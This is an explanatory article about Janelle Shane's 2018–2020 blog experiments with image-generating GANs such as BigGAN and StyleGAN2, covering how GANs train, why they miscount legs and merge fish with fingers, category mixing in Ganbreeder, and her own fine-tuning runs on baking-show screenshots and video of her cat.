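# Janelle Shane's experiments with image-generating GANs, 2018–2020

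## Who is Janelle Shane, and how do the image generators she tested work?

Janelle Shane is an optics researcher in Colorado who writes *AI Weirdness*, a blog about the odd things that machine-learning programs produce. Between August 2018 and the summer of 2020, she published a little over a dozen posts on generative adversarial networks (GANs), programs that learn from a collection of pictures how to make new ones. GANs were then the leading method for generating photorealistic images. Most image generators now use diffusion models instead, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Shane was mainly interested in the pictures that went wrong, and in why a network could make convincing fur but give the animal too many eyes.

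### Shane and her posts

Janelle Shane has a PhD in electrical engineering and a master's in physics, according to her author page at Hachette Book Group, her publisher. The programme note for her Strange Loop conference talk, *Machine learning failures*, says that her day job in 2018 was making computer-controlled holograms for studying the brain. Scientific American reports that she has blogged about neural networks since 2016. Her first book, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019), explains AI to general readers, largely through its mistakes.

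The posts are informal and heavily illustrated, and the Strange Loop note calls the site a "humor blog". They contain no failure rates. Shane chose the pictures and says so. Her Halloween 2018 post introduces "hand-selected images" from a large set that BigGAN's developers had released. In a book excerpt, *Human Art By Artificial Intelligence*, she writes that when she trains networks to produce text, only a tenth or a hundredth of the results are worth showing. Her posts are therefore good evidence that a network can fail in a particular way, but not of how often it does.

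The spring 2020 posts are a different kind of evidence because Shane picked the training pictures and ran the training herself. Her first attempt that spring was also her first time training any image generator, so some of what went wrong may come from a beginner's setup.

These are her GAN posts from the period. Three of them have only approximate dates.

- 17 August 2018: *This AI is bad at drawing but will try anyways*, on AttnGAN, which makes pictures from written descriptions.
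- 30 September 2018: *Imaginary worlds dreamed by BigGAN*, her introduction to BigGAN.
- 31 October 2018: *The creepiest images generated by BigGAN*, a second selection from the developers' released images.
- 26 January 2019: *Welcome to Latent Space*, on mixing BigGAN's categories.
- 7 February 2019: *GANCats*, on the cat version of StyleGAN.
- 15 June 2019: a post on her own sketches, which she ran through NVIDIA's GauGAN.
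- Between January 2019 and April 2020: *What is the opposite of guacamole?*, on reversing BigGAN's categories.
- 27 March 2020: *This is not cozy: AI attempts the Great British Bakeoff*, on training StyleGAN2 with screenshots of a baking show.
- Between 27 March and 17 April 2020: *Nonexistent Easter Eggs*, on making pictures of eggs.
- 17 April 2020: *Trained a neural net on my cat and regret everything*, on training StyleGAN2 with photographs of one cat.
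- 24 April 2020: *A weirdly broken AI*, on an online demo that turns phrases into pictures.
- 4 May 2020: *From Cat to Kitchen: a cautionary tale*, a sequel to the cat and baking experiments.
- Mid-2020: *When data is messy*, on networks that pick up the wrong lesson from their training pictures.

### How a GAN learns

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. It uses two neural networks, each a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. One round of training goes like this:

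1. The computer draws a list of random numbers, z, usually from a bell curve.
2. The generator, G, turns that list into an image, G(z).
3. The discriminator, D, scores the generated image and also a real photograph, x. Each score lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the picture is real.
4. The training program adjusts the discriminator's weights so that real photographs score a little higher and generated images a little lower.
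5. The program adjusts the generator's weights so that its images score a little higher.

In practice, each round uses a batch of images. The last step is possible because the program can calculate how a small change to any pixel would alter the discriminator's score, then trace that effect back to the generator's weights. The generator never receives a real photograph. It learns about dogs or clocks only through corrections that come by way of the discriminator, so a flaw that doesn't affect the score goes uncorrected.

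Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Shane gives a similar summary in the Halloween post, where she says one part makes images and the other tries to tell them from the real thing. She goes too far when she adds that "the GAN thought these looked a lot like the real thing", because the generator runs alone after training and does not check its images. BigGAN's developers published the generators for anyone to use. A discriminator might have given some of her creepiest examples very low scores.

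The contest has a compact mathematical form:

min over G, max over D, of V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E means an average, over real photographs in the first term and over random inputs in the second, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose real photographs score 0.9 and generated images score 0.2. Then V = log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its images score 0.5, while real photographs stay at 0.9, the second term becomes log 0.5 and V falls to about −0.80. Training adjusts the generator's weights to lower V and the discriminator's weights to raise it. The maximum value of V is 0, which it reaches when every real photograph scores 1 and every generated image scores 0.

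For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives a picture the score p_data / (p_data + p_g), where p_data is how likely the picture is among real photographs and p_g is how likely the generator is to produce it. A picture three times as likely to be real as generated scores 0.75. If the generator matches the real photographs exactly, every picture scores 0.5 and V is −log 4, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest V can be against the best possible discriminator, and that only an exact match reaches it.

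That proof describes the target but does not guarantee that training will reach it. It assumes the generator can produce any distribution of images. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, points out that the convergence argument does not apply to real networks, where training adjusts weights.

The formula also has a practical weakness. Early in training, the generated images are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the second term hardly responds to small improvements. If a generated image scores 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D), measured against the discriminator's raw output before its conversion to a probability, is only 0.01 in size. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point. The two-network contest is the same in StyleGAN's face model, which uses this version,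 and in BigGAN, which uses another called the hinge loss. With the hinge loss, the discriminator's scores are no longer probabilities, and it gains nothing from pushing apart pictures that it already separates by a wide enough margin.

### BigGAN

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan built BigGAN at DeepMind and presented it in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018). It can make images of up to 512×512 pixels in any of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled internet photographs.

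A BigGAN generator takes a list of random numbers, z, and a class embedding, a learned list of 128 numbers that specifies the category. The list z has 120 numbers for 128×128 images and 160 for 512×512. The network splits z into chunks of 20 and uses the first to produce a 4×4 starting grid. It then enlarges the grid in stages, using one of the later chunks and the class embedding to adjust each stage. The random numbers can therefore directly affect both the broad layout and the fine detail.

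Much of the improvement came from scale. Brock and colleagues raised the number of images per training step from 256 to 2,048, which alone raised their main quality score by 46 percent. Making each layer 50 percent wider added another 21 percent. They trained on Google's TPU chips, using 128 cores for the smallest images and 512 for the largest, and most models took one to two days. Image quality could drop from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps, known as training collapse, so the team used copies of the models saved before the collapse.

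Two scores measured the results. For the Inception Score (IS), a separate image classifier called Inception labels the generated pictures. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the labels vary across the whole set. It ignores variety within a category, so a model that produced the same perfect goldfish every time it was asked for one would not be penalized. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) takes the same classifier's internal measurements of many real and many generated pictures, and compares the average and spread of the two groups. A lower FID is better, and a model that repeats itself does badly because its spread is too narrow.

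At 128×128, BigGAN raised the best Inception Score from 52.5 to 166.5 and cut the best FID from 18.65 to 7.4. BigGAN's scores depend on a setting that Brock and colleagues call the truncation trick. After training, they redrew any random number in z that fell too far from zero. Tighter limits improve individual pictures but reduce variety, so the same trained network can get a range of scores.

| Model, 128×128 images | Inception Score | FID |
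|---|---|---|
| SA-GAN, the previous best | 52.5 | 18.65 |
| BigGAN, no truncation | 98.8 | 8.7 |
| BigGAN, truncated | 166.3 | 9.6 |
| BigGAN-deep, no truncation | 124.5 | 5.7 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncated | 166.5 | 7.4 |

The two truncated scores are near 166 because the team chose to report the setting at which their model matched real ImageNet photographs held back from training, which score 166. Tighter truncation raised the score of BigGAN-deep, a later and deeper version, to 253, but gave a much worse FID of 25. The results without truncation are a fairer measure of the advance, and there the original BigGAN nearly doubled the previous Inception Score and more than halved the FID. Shane's first posts, in autumn 2018, were about the original BigGAN.

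### StyleGAN

In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) at NVIDIA instead trained a separate network for each subject, with no category input. They also redesigned how random numbers enter the generator.

A traditional generator builds an image from the list of random numbers fed into its first layer. StyleGAN instead starts every image from the same small block of numbers. The 512 random numbers go through a separate eight-layer "mapping network", which turns them into another list of 512, called w. The generator uses w to compute a "style" for each of its 18 layers. Each layer holds many feature maps, which are grids that record where some visual feature is strong or weak, and the style rescales each map by setting its average level and contrast. The next layer's style then overrides those settings, which keeps each style's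 influence fairly local.

Karras and colleagues copied some styles from one face to another to show which features they controlled. Styles for the coarsest layers transferred pose, face shape and glasses. Those for the middle layers controlled hairstyle and whether the eyes were open, and those for the finest layers mostly changed the colour scheme. Extra random noise, added pixel by pixel, determined details such as where individual hairs fall.

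In tests by Karras and colleagues, the mapping network improved image quality and made individual attributes easier to isolate. They illustrate its purpose with a training set that has no long-haired men. The original random numbers follow a bell curve with no gap for the missing combination, so a generator that used them directly would have to distort how it uses them to avoid that combination, and hair length would become entangled with sex. The distribution of the list w can instead take whatever shape the data requires.

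StyleGAN's face version learned from 70,000 Flickr photographs, aligned and cropped, and produced 1024×1024-pixel images. Training took about a week on eight graphics processors. Its FID was 4.40, while separate versions trained on bedrooms, cars and internet cat pictures scored 2.65, 3.27 and 8.53. Each score measures how far a version's images are from its own training pictures, at its own image size, so ranking these scores against BigGAN's makes little sense. Shane's training experiments used StyleGAN2, NVIDIA's December 2019 revision.

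### Latent space and fine-tuning

A generator's latent space is the set of all the number lists it can accept. Each list is a point in that space, and nearby points usually give similar images. In her book excerpt, Shane asks the reader to picture "chicken" and "dog" as two points, with "chickendogs" that have feathers and floppy ears on the straight line between them. With BigGAN, this mixing can be almost literal arithmetic. If a user averages the class embeddings for two categories and keeps z the same, the generator draws something in between. Brock and colleagues found that the pose often stays the same when the category changes in this way. Joel Simon's website Ganbreeder let people who could not program do this kind of mixing, and Shane used it for her posts on latent space and on opposites.

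Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained network on new pictures. In her book excerpt, Shane uses the broader term "transfer learning". The training rounds work as before, but the discriminator receives new photographs and the weights start from useful values instead of random ones. A generator trained on faces can already produce sharp edges and plausible shading, so it needs less correction than an untrained one. Shane began her April 2020 cat experiment with a copy of StyleGAN2 trained on human faces.

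## What did she find in BigGAN's pictures?

Shane's two 2018 posts on BigGAN drew on a large set of sample images that its developers released with their paper. She opened the first, on 30 September, with pictures from the paper, some of which could pass for photographs. She then turned to the released set because, as she wrote on AI Weirdness, "some of the less photorealistic ones are the most interesting."

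### What went wrong, and what went right

The most obvious fault was that things had the wrong number of parts. Clocks had too many hands, and spiders and frogs had too many eyes and legs. The occasional train had two ends, by which Shane presumably meant two fronts. She described counting as a weakness of GANs in general. Engadget's *'AmalGAN' melds AI imagination with human intuition to create art* (2018) says BigGAN's spiders had anywhere from four to 17 legs.

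BigGAN also regularly failed at lettering. Clock faces and signs carried marks that looked like writing from a distance but belonged to no alphabet. Shane guessed that the network was trying to reconcile all the alphabets and characters in its training pictures. In the Halloween post, she called the result a "strange unearthly script" and said it was typical of GAN images.

The pictures of people, with their distorted faces and bodies, disturbed her most. She attributed this to humans noticing very small faults in other humans. A misplaced eye that might only be funny on a frog can be upsetting on a person, even when the network has done a comparatively good job.

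Shane showed the merged objects at Halloween. BigGAN's "microphone" pictures had performers in them but no microphone. In "pan pipes", a face had what looked like a row of teeth, which were apparently the pipes. The category she called the worst seemed to be baby bottles, where the network had combined the bottle with a human head. She had also once seen a cross between a person and an oboe.

She also praised much about the same pictures, writing on AI Weirdness that BigGAN's "textures are spot on." The landscapes and cityscapes followed ordinary rules of composition and lighting, even when she couldn't tell what was in them. Some images of tiny unidentifiable objects had the soft focus of close-up photography. The performers without microphones stood under convincing stage lights, and the cursed-looking teddy bears were properly fuzzy.

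### Why people merged with fish

Shane returned to the missing microphones in *When data is messy*, posted on AI Weirdness on 3 July 2020, and this time she looked at the training photographs. Her main example was the tench, a freshwater fish. Researchers at the University of Tübingen had trained a network to recognise images and then had it mark the pixels that mattered most for "tench". It marked human fingertips against a green background. Most of the tench photographs in its training data showed somebody holding up the fish as a trophy.

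BigGAN learned from the same collection, ImageNet. When Shane asked it for tenches, she got white men holding something green and speckled. The men were much more distinct than the green thing, which sometimes had the texture of a fish but never a clear head and tail. Its lower fins blended into many pink fingers.

The label "tench" applies to a whole photograph, without marking which part is the fish. The discriminator also compares whole pictures during training. A tench alone on a plain background would be unlike most of the real photographs with that label, so training pushes the generator towards men with fish. Microphones, flutes and oboes take up so little of their photographs that a generator can leave them out and still match nearly everything else. Baby bottles probably have a similar problem, since people tend to photograph them in use, although Shane did not explain that case.

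She suspected labelling mistakes in other categories. Some of BigGAN's "football helmet" pictures showed people with no helmet, and a few showed what looked like baseball helmets.

This explains why there is a person in the picture, but not why the person and the object run together, because no photograph shows fingers growing out of a fin. A network could learn that tenches appear with fishermen and still draw the two separately. The same blending occurs in the post's pictures from "bicycle built for two", where riders belong. The wheels are floppy, the spokes are disconnected, and Shane could hardly separate the riders from the bicycles.

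Shane also criticised ImageNet more broadly. Its makers had gathered the pictures automatically from the internet, and the paid workers who labelled them had let through offensive material and images of people who seemed not to have consented. She pointed out that most of the generated people in her post were white.

Another kind of hybrid has a different cause. In the Halloween post, Shane mentioned that BigGAN had crossed a dog with a tennis ball during training to make a "dogball". Brock and colleagues call this class leakage, meaning that features of one category turn up in pictures of another. Their example came from a partly trained model. Leakage happens when the network has not yet learned to keep two categories apart, so more training should help. More training would not remove the fingers from the tench pictures, because the photographs in that category contain both the fish and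 the fingers. Dogs and tennis balls also appear together in many photographs, so the dogball could have both causes. The "catflowers" and "hendogs" that Shane also listed are harder to explain by shared photographs.

### Mixing categories in Ganbreeder

People could make hybrids on purpose with Ganbreeder, which Joel Simon later renamed Artbreeder and extended with StyleGAN models. In *Welcome to Latent Space*, her January 2019 post on AI Weirdness, Shane described a category's class embedding as instructions for how to "smoosh and stretch and color random noise". One embedding turns the noise into a daisy, and another turns the same noise into a saluki, a long-haired hunting dog. Averaging the two embeddings gave what she called "dogflowers".

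Suppose each category had just two numbers, the first controlling fur and the second controlling petals, with saluki at (4, 0) and daisy at (0, 6). Adding half of each would give (2, 3), so the picture would have some fur and some petals.

Subtraction works in the same way, and Shane came to it by accident. For a post of 3 May about invented racehorse names (AI Weirdness, 2019), she wanted pictures of horses but could not find a "horse" category, so she used "horse cart". (A year later she noted that ImageNet does have a horse category, but it is called "sorrel", a coat colour.) She tried to remove the cart by moving away from "shopping cart" in *What is the opposite of guacamole?*, which dates from about 10 May 2019, since it describes the racehorse pictures as last week's work.

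Let the two numbers now stand for fur and wheels, with horse cart at (3, 4) and shopping cart at (0, 4). Shane used 75 percent of the first and −75 percent of the second:

0.75 × (3, 4) − 0.75 × (0, 4) = (2.25, 0)

The wheels disappeared but most of the fur stayed, and her picture became a four-legged creature. Its face looked like a dog's, so she subtracted some dog as well.

Setting a single category to −100 percent reverses the sign of every number. If the numbers stood for softness and size, guacamole might be (5, −3), and its opposite, (−5, 3), would be hard and large. BigGAN's 128 numbers have no such neat meanings, but the calculation is the same. These are some of the results that she reported on AI Weirdness and in the January post:

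| Recipe | Result |
|---|---|
| Half saluki, half daisy | "Dogflowers" |
| Half horse cart, half great grey owl | A horse cart with feathers and an owl's face |
| 75% horse cart, minus 75% shopping cart | A furry four-legged creature without wheels |
| Guacamole at −100% | A tower; a cloaked figure |
| Opposite of birdhouse | A kind of cat |
| Opposite of drilling platform | A leafy green creature |

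Ganbreeder's hybrids look smoother than the double exposure you would get by averaging two photographs pixel by pixel. Ganbreeder averages the instructions first and then runs the generator once, producing a single picture with one set of edges and shadows. The random numbers stay the same throughout, and Brock and colleagues found that the pose often does too.

Sanderson saw the same thing in animations that moved from one category to another (*BigGAN interpolations*, 2018). Poses carried over between quite different animals, and a cat's eyes became a dog's eyes. He thought this suggested that the network in some sense "understands" the scene. A more modest explanation is that the layers that place a cat's eyes probably place a dog's eyes too, because BigGAN uses one set of weights for all 1,000 categories and the class embedding only adjusts them.

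Dogs kept appearing in Shane's mixtures even when she hadn't asked for them. She put this down to the number of dogs in the training pictures. In *Interpolating GANs to Scaffold Autotelic Creativity* (2020), Epstein, Boulais and colleagues describe their website Meet the Ganimals, which bred hybrids from BigGAN's 396 animal categories. Of these, 118 were dogs, so a user who picked two different categories at random would get at least one dog about half the time. They reduced the share of dogs in some of the site's mixtures to get more variety.

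Shane saw some logic in the opposites. Small indoor things tended to give large landscapes, and organic things tended to give geometric ones. But she warned that retraining the network on the same pictures might give very different opposites, because of random differences in training. A pattern in a few opposites from one trained network could easily be particular to that network, since BigGAN trained only on its 1,000 category lists. The discriminator never judged a picture made from minus guacamole, so nothing in training determined what it should look like. The discriminator never judged the halfway points either, but they lie between two places where the network had learned what to produce.

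### The demo that matched spellings

By April 2020 Shane knew the ImageNet categories well enough to work out what was wrong with somebody else's program, an online demo that was supposed to draw whatever phrase a user typed in. According to a link on AI Weirdness, the demo was text2img, from the company DeepAI. Some results were plausible, but others were recognisable pictures of completely the wrong thing.

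She tried more prompts and noticed that the pictures all seemed to come from ImageNet categories. When a phrase wasn't a category, the program appeared to use the one spelled most similarly. "The end of the world" produced hen of the woods, a large ruffled mushroom. "Horse riding a bicycle" seemed to become "house finch", and "God" became "hog".

A reader, Vincent Tjeng, then supplied the exact rule, which Shane added to the post. The program picked the category whose name it could reach from the phrase with the fewest edits. "God" becomes "hog" with two changed letters. Shane never worked out why "Tyrannosaurus eating pizza" gave her what looked like a measuring cup. Still, she was right that the fault lay in how the program chose a category, before it drew anything.

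### Did she just pick the worst pictures?

Shane chose which BigGAN pictures to show, and said so. They came from the developers' own samples, so she could not have caused the failures by using an odd setting or a badly trained copy. But the developers' set may not have been random either. In an earlier version of the September post, AI Weirdness (2018), Shane suggested that someone from the BigGAN team might have chosen the released images, a remark she left out of a later version.

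Andrew Brock, BigGAN's first author, described the same strengths and weaknesses. In *Why machines dream of spiders with 15 legs*, Gray (2018) quotes him as saying that the network is good at textures such as fur, grass and sky but "struggles with counting", which is why its spiders have too many legs. Brock had reason to present his network favorably, and he had seen far more of its output than Shane had. His account makes it unlikely that she based the pattern on a few unusual images, though it doesn't include a failure rate.

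In her Halloween post, Shane wrote that the images took enough power to run the city of Cleveland for six days, and credited the calculation to the data artist Jer Thorp. *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art* (Hertzmann, 2019) cites a post by Thorp for a far smaller amount, about six months of electricity for one American household. The household figure is much more plausible for one or two days of training on 512 processor cores.

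### Who makes the art?

In September 2018, Shane wrote that BigGAN had no intentions and that ImageNet was a purely practical collection. She thought the art came from the person who searched the output for compelling images or arranged them to tell a story, which she called "an artistic act". She expected such programs to become collaborators for human artists and did not expect them to replace anyone.

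In her 2019 book, Shane extended this to the rest of the process. The artist also chooses the training pictures, decides when to stop training, and picks a route through latent space. She argued that people who call their AI the artist overrate the program and underrate themselves and the people who designed the algorithm. By contrast, Alex Reben, an artist who used BigGAN in the same period, had a Microsoft captioning program title his pictures and told Engadget that he enjoyed "removing more and more of a human from the process".

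Simon, who made Ganbreeder, later doubted that choosing among a model's outputs is enough to make art. In *Beyond Slop*, an essay that grew out of talks he gave in 2025, he recalls loving the strange hybrids people found on the site in 2019. In 2020 the site added portrait models and became popular on TikTok, and many users began recreating existing characters. He felt something close to disgust at the flood of portraits, which he calls "probably the world's first mass slop". Users were still picking their favourites, so selection alone can't explain the difference. Simon thinks that art needs an open-ended process in which the maker discovers the idea while working, and that most current AI tools leave this out because they turn a description straight into a finished picture. Shane could fairly reply that the training images had changed too, and that a model trained only on portraits offers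 much less to discover than one trained on guacamole, geysers and 118 kinds of dog.

Simon adds that Ganbreeder's negative categories, which Shane used for her opposites, were a happy accident of an early design, and that most such accidents have disappeared from newer models. The failures have become rarer too. Helliwell argues in *The Aesthetics of AI Art* that AI pictures are weird because the system fails in ways a human would not. A child's drawing of a cat may be badly out of proportion, but it usually has a head, legs and a tail, while a failed GAN cat can be a lump of well-rendered fur. If Helliwell is right, the weirdness should fade as the systems improve. Helliwell encountered this when illustrating the paper, and had to go back to an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion to get a weird enough picture of a cat riding a frog.

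## Why did StyleGAN manage faces but not cats or a baking show?

Shane's explanation was that a GAN does well when its training pictures show much the same thing in much the same way, and badly when they vary. She first gave it in August 2018, a month before she wrote about BigGAN, and was still giving it in spring 2020, after training StyleGAN2 herself.

### Birds, then everything

The August 2018 post was about AttnGAN, which draws a picture from a written description. Xu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *AttnGAN* (2017) that their model works in three stages. The first uses a summary of the whole sentence to sketch rough shapes and colours at 64×64 pixels. The next two enlarge the sketch to 256×256, giving most weight in each region to the words most relevant to it.

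The team trained one version on 8,855 photographs of birds and another on 80,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Shane gave both versions the same caption about a bird. The bird version did well, except that it left out the beak, which the caption hadn't mentioned. The broader version's bird was hard to recognise. Shane wrote on AI Weirdness that this version had so much to handle that "the algorithm spreads itself too thin." It also never quite got the number of orifices right on a human face. For "a sheep", it drew the sheep and then covered the rest of the scene in wool.

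Xu and colleagues agreed that the everyday scenes looked less photorealistic than the birds. The scenes had a higher Inception Score (25.89, against 4.36 for the birds), but that score increases with variety of subject, and a set of only birds has little variety.

The broader version had nine times as many training pictures as the bird version, so its problem was not a shortage of pictures overall, though it may have had fewer pictures of birds. A narrow subject did not guarantee good pictures either, since Xu and colleagues report that even the bird version sometimes produced birds with several heads, eyes or tails.

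### StyleGAN's cats

StyleGAN allows a better comparison, because NVIDIA used the same network design and training setup for faces and for cats. In *GANCats*, her February 2019 post on AI Weirdness, Shane wrote that the network was better at fur than at placing legs and tails. When it generated a litter of kittens, one was normal and the rest were "haunted". She suspected that pictures with several subjects were harder for some reason. The people who appeared beside the cats looked even worse, although the same design produced excellent portraits when trained only on faces. Shane concluded that the difference was "all in the training data."

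Karras and colleagues showed the cat version of StyleGAN 70 million images during training, counting repeats, and the face version only 25 million, so a shorter training run can't explain why the cats came out worse. The cat pictures were also much smaller, at 256×256 pixels instead of 1024×1024.

The face photographs were more uniform than the cat photographs. NVIDIA had aligned and cropped the faces, so the heads were all in similar positions. The cat collection mixed close-ups with wide shots, and some pictures contained several cats or a person. In Live Science's *AI Sucks at Making Adorable Cat Photos*, Shane said there were upside-down cats, cats curled up in a ball, and "stuff in there that's not just a picture of a cat". Karras and colleagues also attributed the difficulty to varied poses, zoom levels and backgrounds.

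Some of the oddities in Shane's post came from the training images instead. The network added white block lettering to some cats because the collection included internet memes. It also produced garbled versions of the watermark from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, and many of its cats resembled Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity with a permanent scowl. Apart from the spelling, these details match the training data quite well, unlike the misplaced legs, which real cats don't have. Removing the memes would get rid of the lettering, but the network would still have to learn what a cat looks like in every pose.

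Variety also seems to matter more in some subjects than in others. NVIDIA's bedroom version trained for as long as the cat version, at the same image size, but its FID was less than a third as high. Bedrooms vary in their furniture, colours and camera angles, but beds don't change shape the way cats do when they curl up, so the network probably had fewer arrangements of parts to learn.

If the problem is that the network is too small for the variety of images it has to learn, a bigger network should do better. BigGAN's results give some support for this. Brock and colleagues also trained it on 292 million photographs with 8,500 labels, a far broader collection than ImageNet, and doubling the width of the layers cut the FID from 23.48 to 13.75. They saw no benefit from making the layers that wide on ImageNet.

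### Three training runs

For her first run, in March 2020, Shane took 55,000 screenshots from *The Great British Bake Off*, a television contest for amateur bakers. She used RunwayML, a web service for training networks without writing code, and started from the StyleGAN2 model that NVIDIA had trained on 70,000 faces. This seemed a reasonable choice for a show full of people.

Shane wrote on AI Weirdness that almost the first thing the network did was erase all the faces, leaving photographic detail only in the hair. People reappeared after many more training steps, but they never looked as good as the original portraits, and eventually further training stopped helping. The finished pictures resembled the baking show at a glance, with green countryside and plausible bunting, but the bread floated and the bakers had vague faces or none.

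Shane thought the baking-show screenshots were too varied, since the network now had to draw bodies, tents, cakes, hands and sometimes squirrels as well as faces. She also suspected that how well it drew a face depended on where the face was in the picture. Even the original model distorted any face at the edge.

The faces may have disappeared first because of how a GAN trains. The discriminator was now comparing the generator's pictures with screenshots in which a face could be any size and anywhere in the frame, so a large face in the exact centre of every picture would have been an easy sign of a fake. Removing it would have raised the generator's score quickly, even though the generator would later need faces elsewhere.

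Shane repeated the experiment a few times with different numbers of screenshots and different ways of cropping them. Each time, the network gave food a different texture, and she named three of these voidcake, floating dough and terror blueberry.

In April Shane narrowed the task to one cat in more or less one pose. She filmed her cat, Char, sitting still for two minutes, extracted 3,934 frames from the video, and trained the face model on them for 3,000 steps, which took about five hours. She showed four of the resulting cats on AI Weirdness. Two looked fairly good except for their whiskers, one had two pupils in the same eye, and one had a long nose like a dog's.

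Before it reached that point, the network produced people with tortoiseshell fur on their faces, some with striped moustaches. Shane noticed that the human features faded into plain fur and the cat's features then formed out of it, rather than human eyes turning into cat eyes. As a result, some pictures had four eyes and others had none. A few of the half-formed cats still had faint glasses.

The third run, in May, was a Twitter user's idea. Shane took the finished cat model and trained it on about 50,000 frames of the baking show. She described its progress on AI Weirdness:

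- At step 340, the cats were coming apart but not turning into people.
- At step 690, nothing was recognisable. The pictures had begun to fall into a few uniform types, and many were stripey.
- At step 1,150, the stripes had become ripples and the colours were closer to the show's. Rough human figures had appeared, with what looked like heavy stubble.
- At step 3,000, the people were easier to make out, but their faces were rippled and had far too many openings.

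She stopped there, with pictures that she thought were much worse than those from March.

### How much do the runs prove?

The cat run succeeded where the baking run had failed, as Shane's explanation predicts. But the runs differed in the number of pictures and the kind of subject as well as in variety, and she judged the results by eye. The cat was also an extremely easy subject. Its 3,934 frames came from two minutes of video, or about 33 per second, so each frame was nearly the same as the next, and Shane later called them "virtually identical".

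With frames that similar, the network may have done little more than copy. In *When Do GANs Replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that the size and complexity of the training collection both affect copying in BigGAN and StyleGAN2. Image quality followed a U-shaped curve as collections grew, which would mean good pictures from very small and very large collections and worse ones in between. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) reports strong copying by diffusion models with small training sets, but notes that earlier GAN studies had not found any.

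Char's network was not copying frames exactly, because it generated a cat with two pupils in one eye, which no frame shows. It is hard to tell how much it did copy. Researchers often check for copying by finding the training picture closest to each generated one, but any good picture of Char in that pose would closely match some frame, even if the network had not copied it.

*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, June 2020) provided a better test of Shane's idea, though that was not its purpose. It describes training StyleGAN2 from scratch on about 5,000 close-ups of many different cats. A new method randomly altered the pictures before they reached the discriminator, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. Nearly all the generated cats looked convincing, and the FID was 3.55 with the new method and 5.13 without it. StyleGAN2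 could therefore handle many different cats when the photographs were framed in the same way. Consistent framing was not always enough, however. A similar set of dog close-ups scored 7.40 with the method and 19.37 without it.

The same paper offers another possible reason why the baking run stalled. When a collection is too small, the discriminator starts to memorise it and its corrections become less useful to the generator, so the pictures stop improving and then get worse. Without the paper's new method, StyleGAN2 generally made poor pictures when trained on fewer than 30,000 faces. Shane thought her 55,000 screenshots were plenty, but consecutive frames from one shot of a television programme can be nearly identical, so she may have had far fewer useful pictures than that.

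A simpler problem with comparing the two baking runs is that Shane gives the number of training steps only for the second. She thought it might catch up with the first after several thousand more.

### Would a more varied starting model have helped?

In the May post, Shane suggested that the cat model was such a bad starting point because fine-tuning goes better from a model that already produces varied pictures. If so, a model trained on many kinds of object might be a better starting point than even the face model. She said that she was only speculating.

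The main published evidence at first pointed the other way. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Transferring GANs*, worked with an older type of GAN and small 64×64 pictures. One of their experiments was quite close to Shane's. They trained on 50,000 photographs of kitchens from several different starting points:

| Starting model | FID on kitchens |
|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 28.54 |
| ImageNet | 34.35 |
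| Places (205 kinds of scene) | 34.59 |
| Celebrity faces | 38.41 |
| None (training from scratch) | 42.43 |

For generating kitchens, a model trained on the Places collection was a worse starting point than one trained only on bedrooms, even though Places includes several thousand kitchens. Wang and colleagues concluded that it was better to start from many pictures of one or a few subjects than from fewer pictures of each of many subjects. But the model trained on faces was the least helpful of the four starting models for kitchens.

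Researchers were already changing their views on which images to pretrain on when Shane wrote. *On Leveraging Pretrained GANs for Generation with Limited Data* (February 2020) recommended a large, diverse dataset such as ImageNet. In June, Karras and colleagues reported that success with StyleGAN2 seemed to depend mainly on the diversity of the original training images, and less on their similarity to the new subject. A model trained on dogs was as good a starting point for human faces as one trained on celebrities. The dog model also worked for LSUN Cat, where models trained on less varied images failed.

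Grigoryev, Voynov and Babenko ran the most thorough test in *When, Why, and Which Pretrained GANs Are Useful?* (2022). They trained StyleGAN2 on eight collections and used each resulting model as a starting point for training on the others. The ImageNet model was usually among the best starting points, although its own pictures were poor, with an FID of 49.8. Starting from it gave an FID of 4.86 on faces, compared with 5.35 from scratch, and 2.56 on bedrooms, compared with 2.97. Grigoryev and his colleagues attributed the opposite finding from 2018 to the weaker GANs of the time.

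They illustrated the reason with a toy problem in which a GAN has to produce points in ten clusters arranged in a circle. One starting model scattered its points around a wide ring, and another produced points around only three of the clusters. The ring model was less accurate at first, but it had points near every cluster, so the discriminator only had to push each one a short way. After training, the ring model covered more clusters than the other model.

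Shane's cat model was an extreme version of the second case, since it could draw only one animal in a few poses. Her guess therefore holds up as a general rule and probably applies to her own run. Grigoryev and colleagues didn't test a starting model as narrow as hers. But for photographs of churches, two of their starting models led to FIDs of 3.99 and 6.79, both worse than the 3.16 they got by training from scratch.

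Starting from an ImageNet model might still have disappointed Shane. Grigoryev and colleagues found that the starting model mainly affected how much of the new subject a network covered, and had much less effect on how realistic each picture looked. Shane might have got a wider range of scenes without getting better faces. Their networks also trained for far longer, on 25 million images each, or about 75 hours on eight graphics processors. Shane's third run had the same number of steps as the cat run, so it probably took about five hours.

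### Collapse and stagnation

The stripes at step 690 worried Shane because she saw them as a warning of mode collapse. She used the term for several kinds of breakdown, including pictures that turn garish and abstract or dissolve into what she called "samey white glue". Goodfellow defines it more narrowly, as a generator giving the same output for different random inputs. He says complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, with many pictures sharing a colour or texture, or showing the same dog from different angles.

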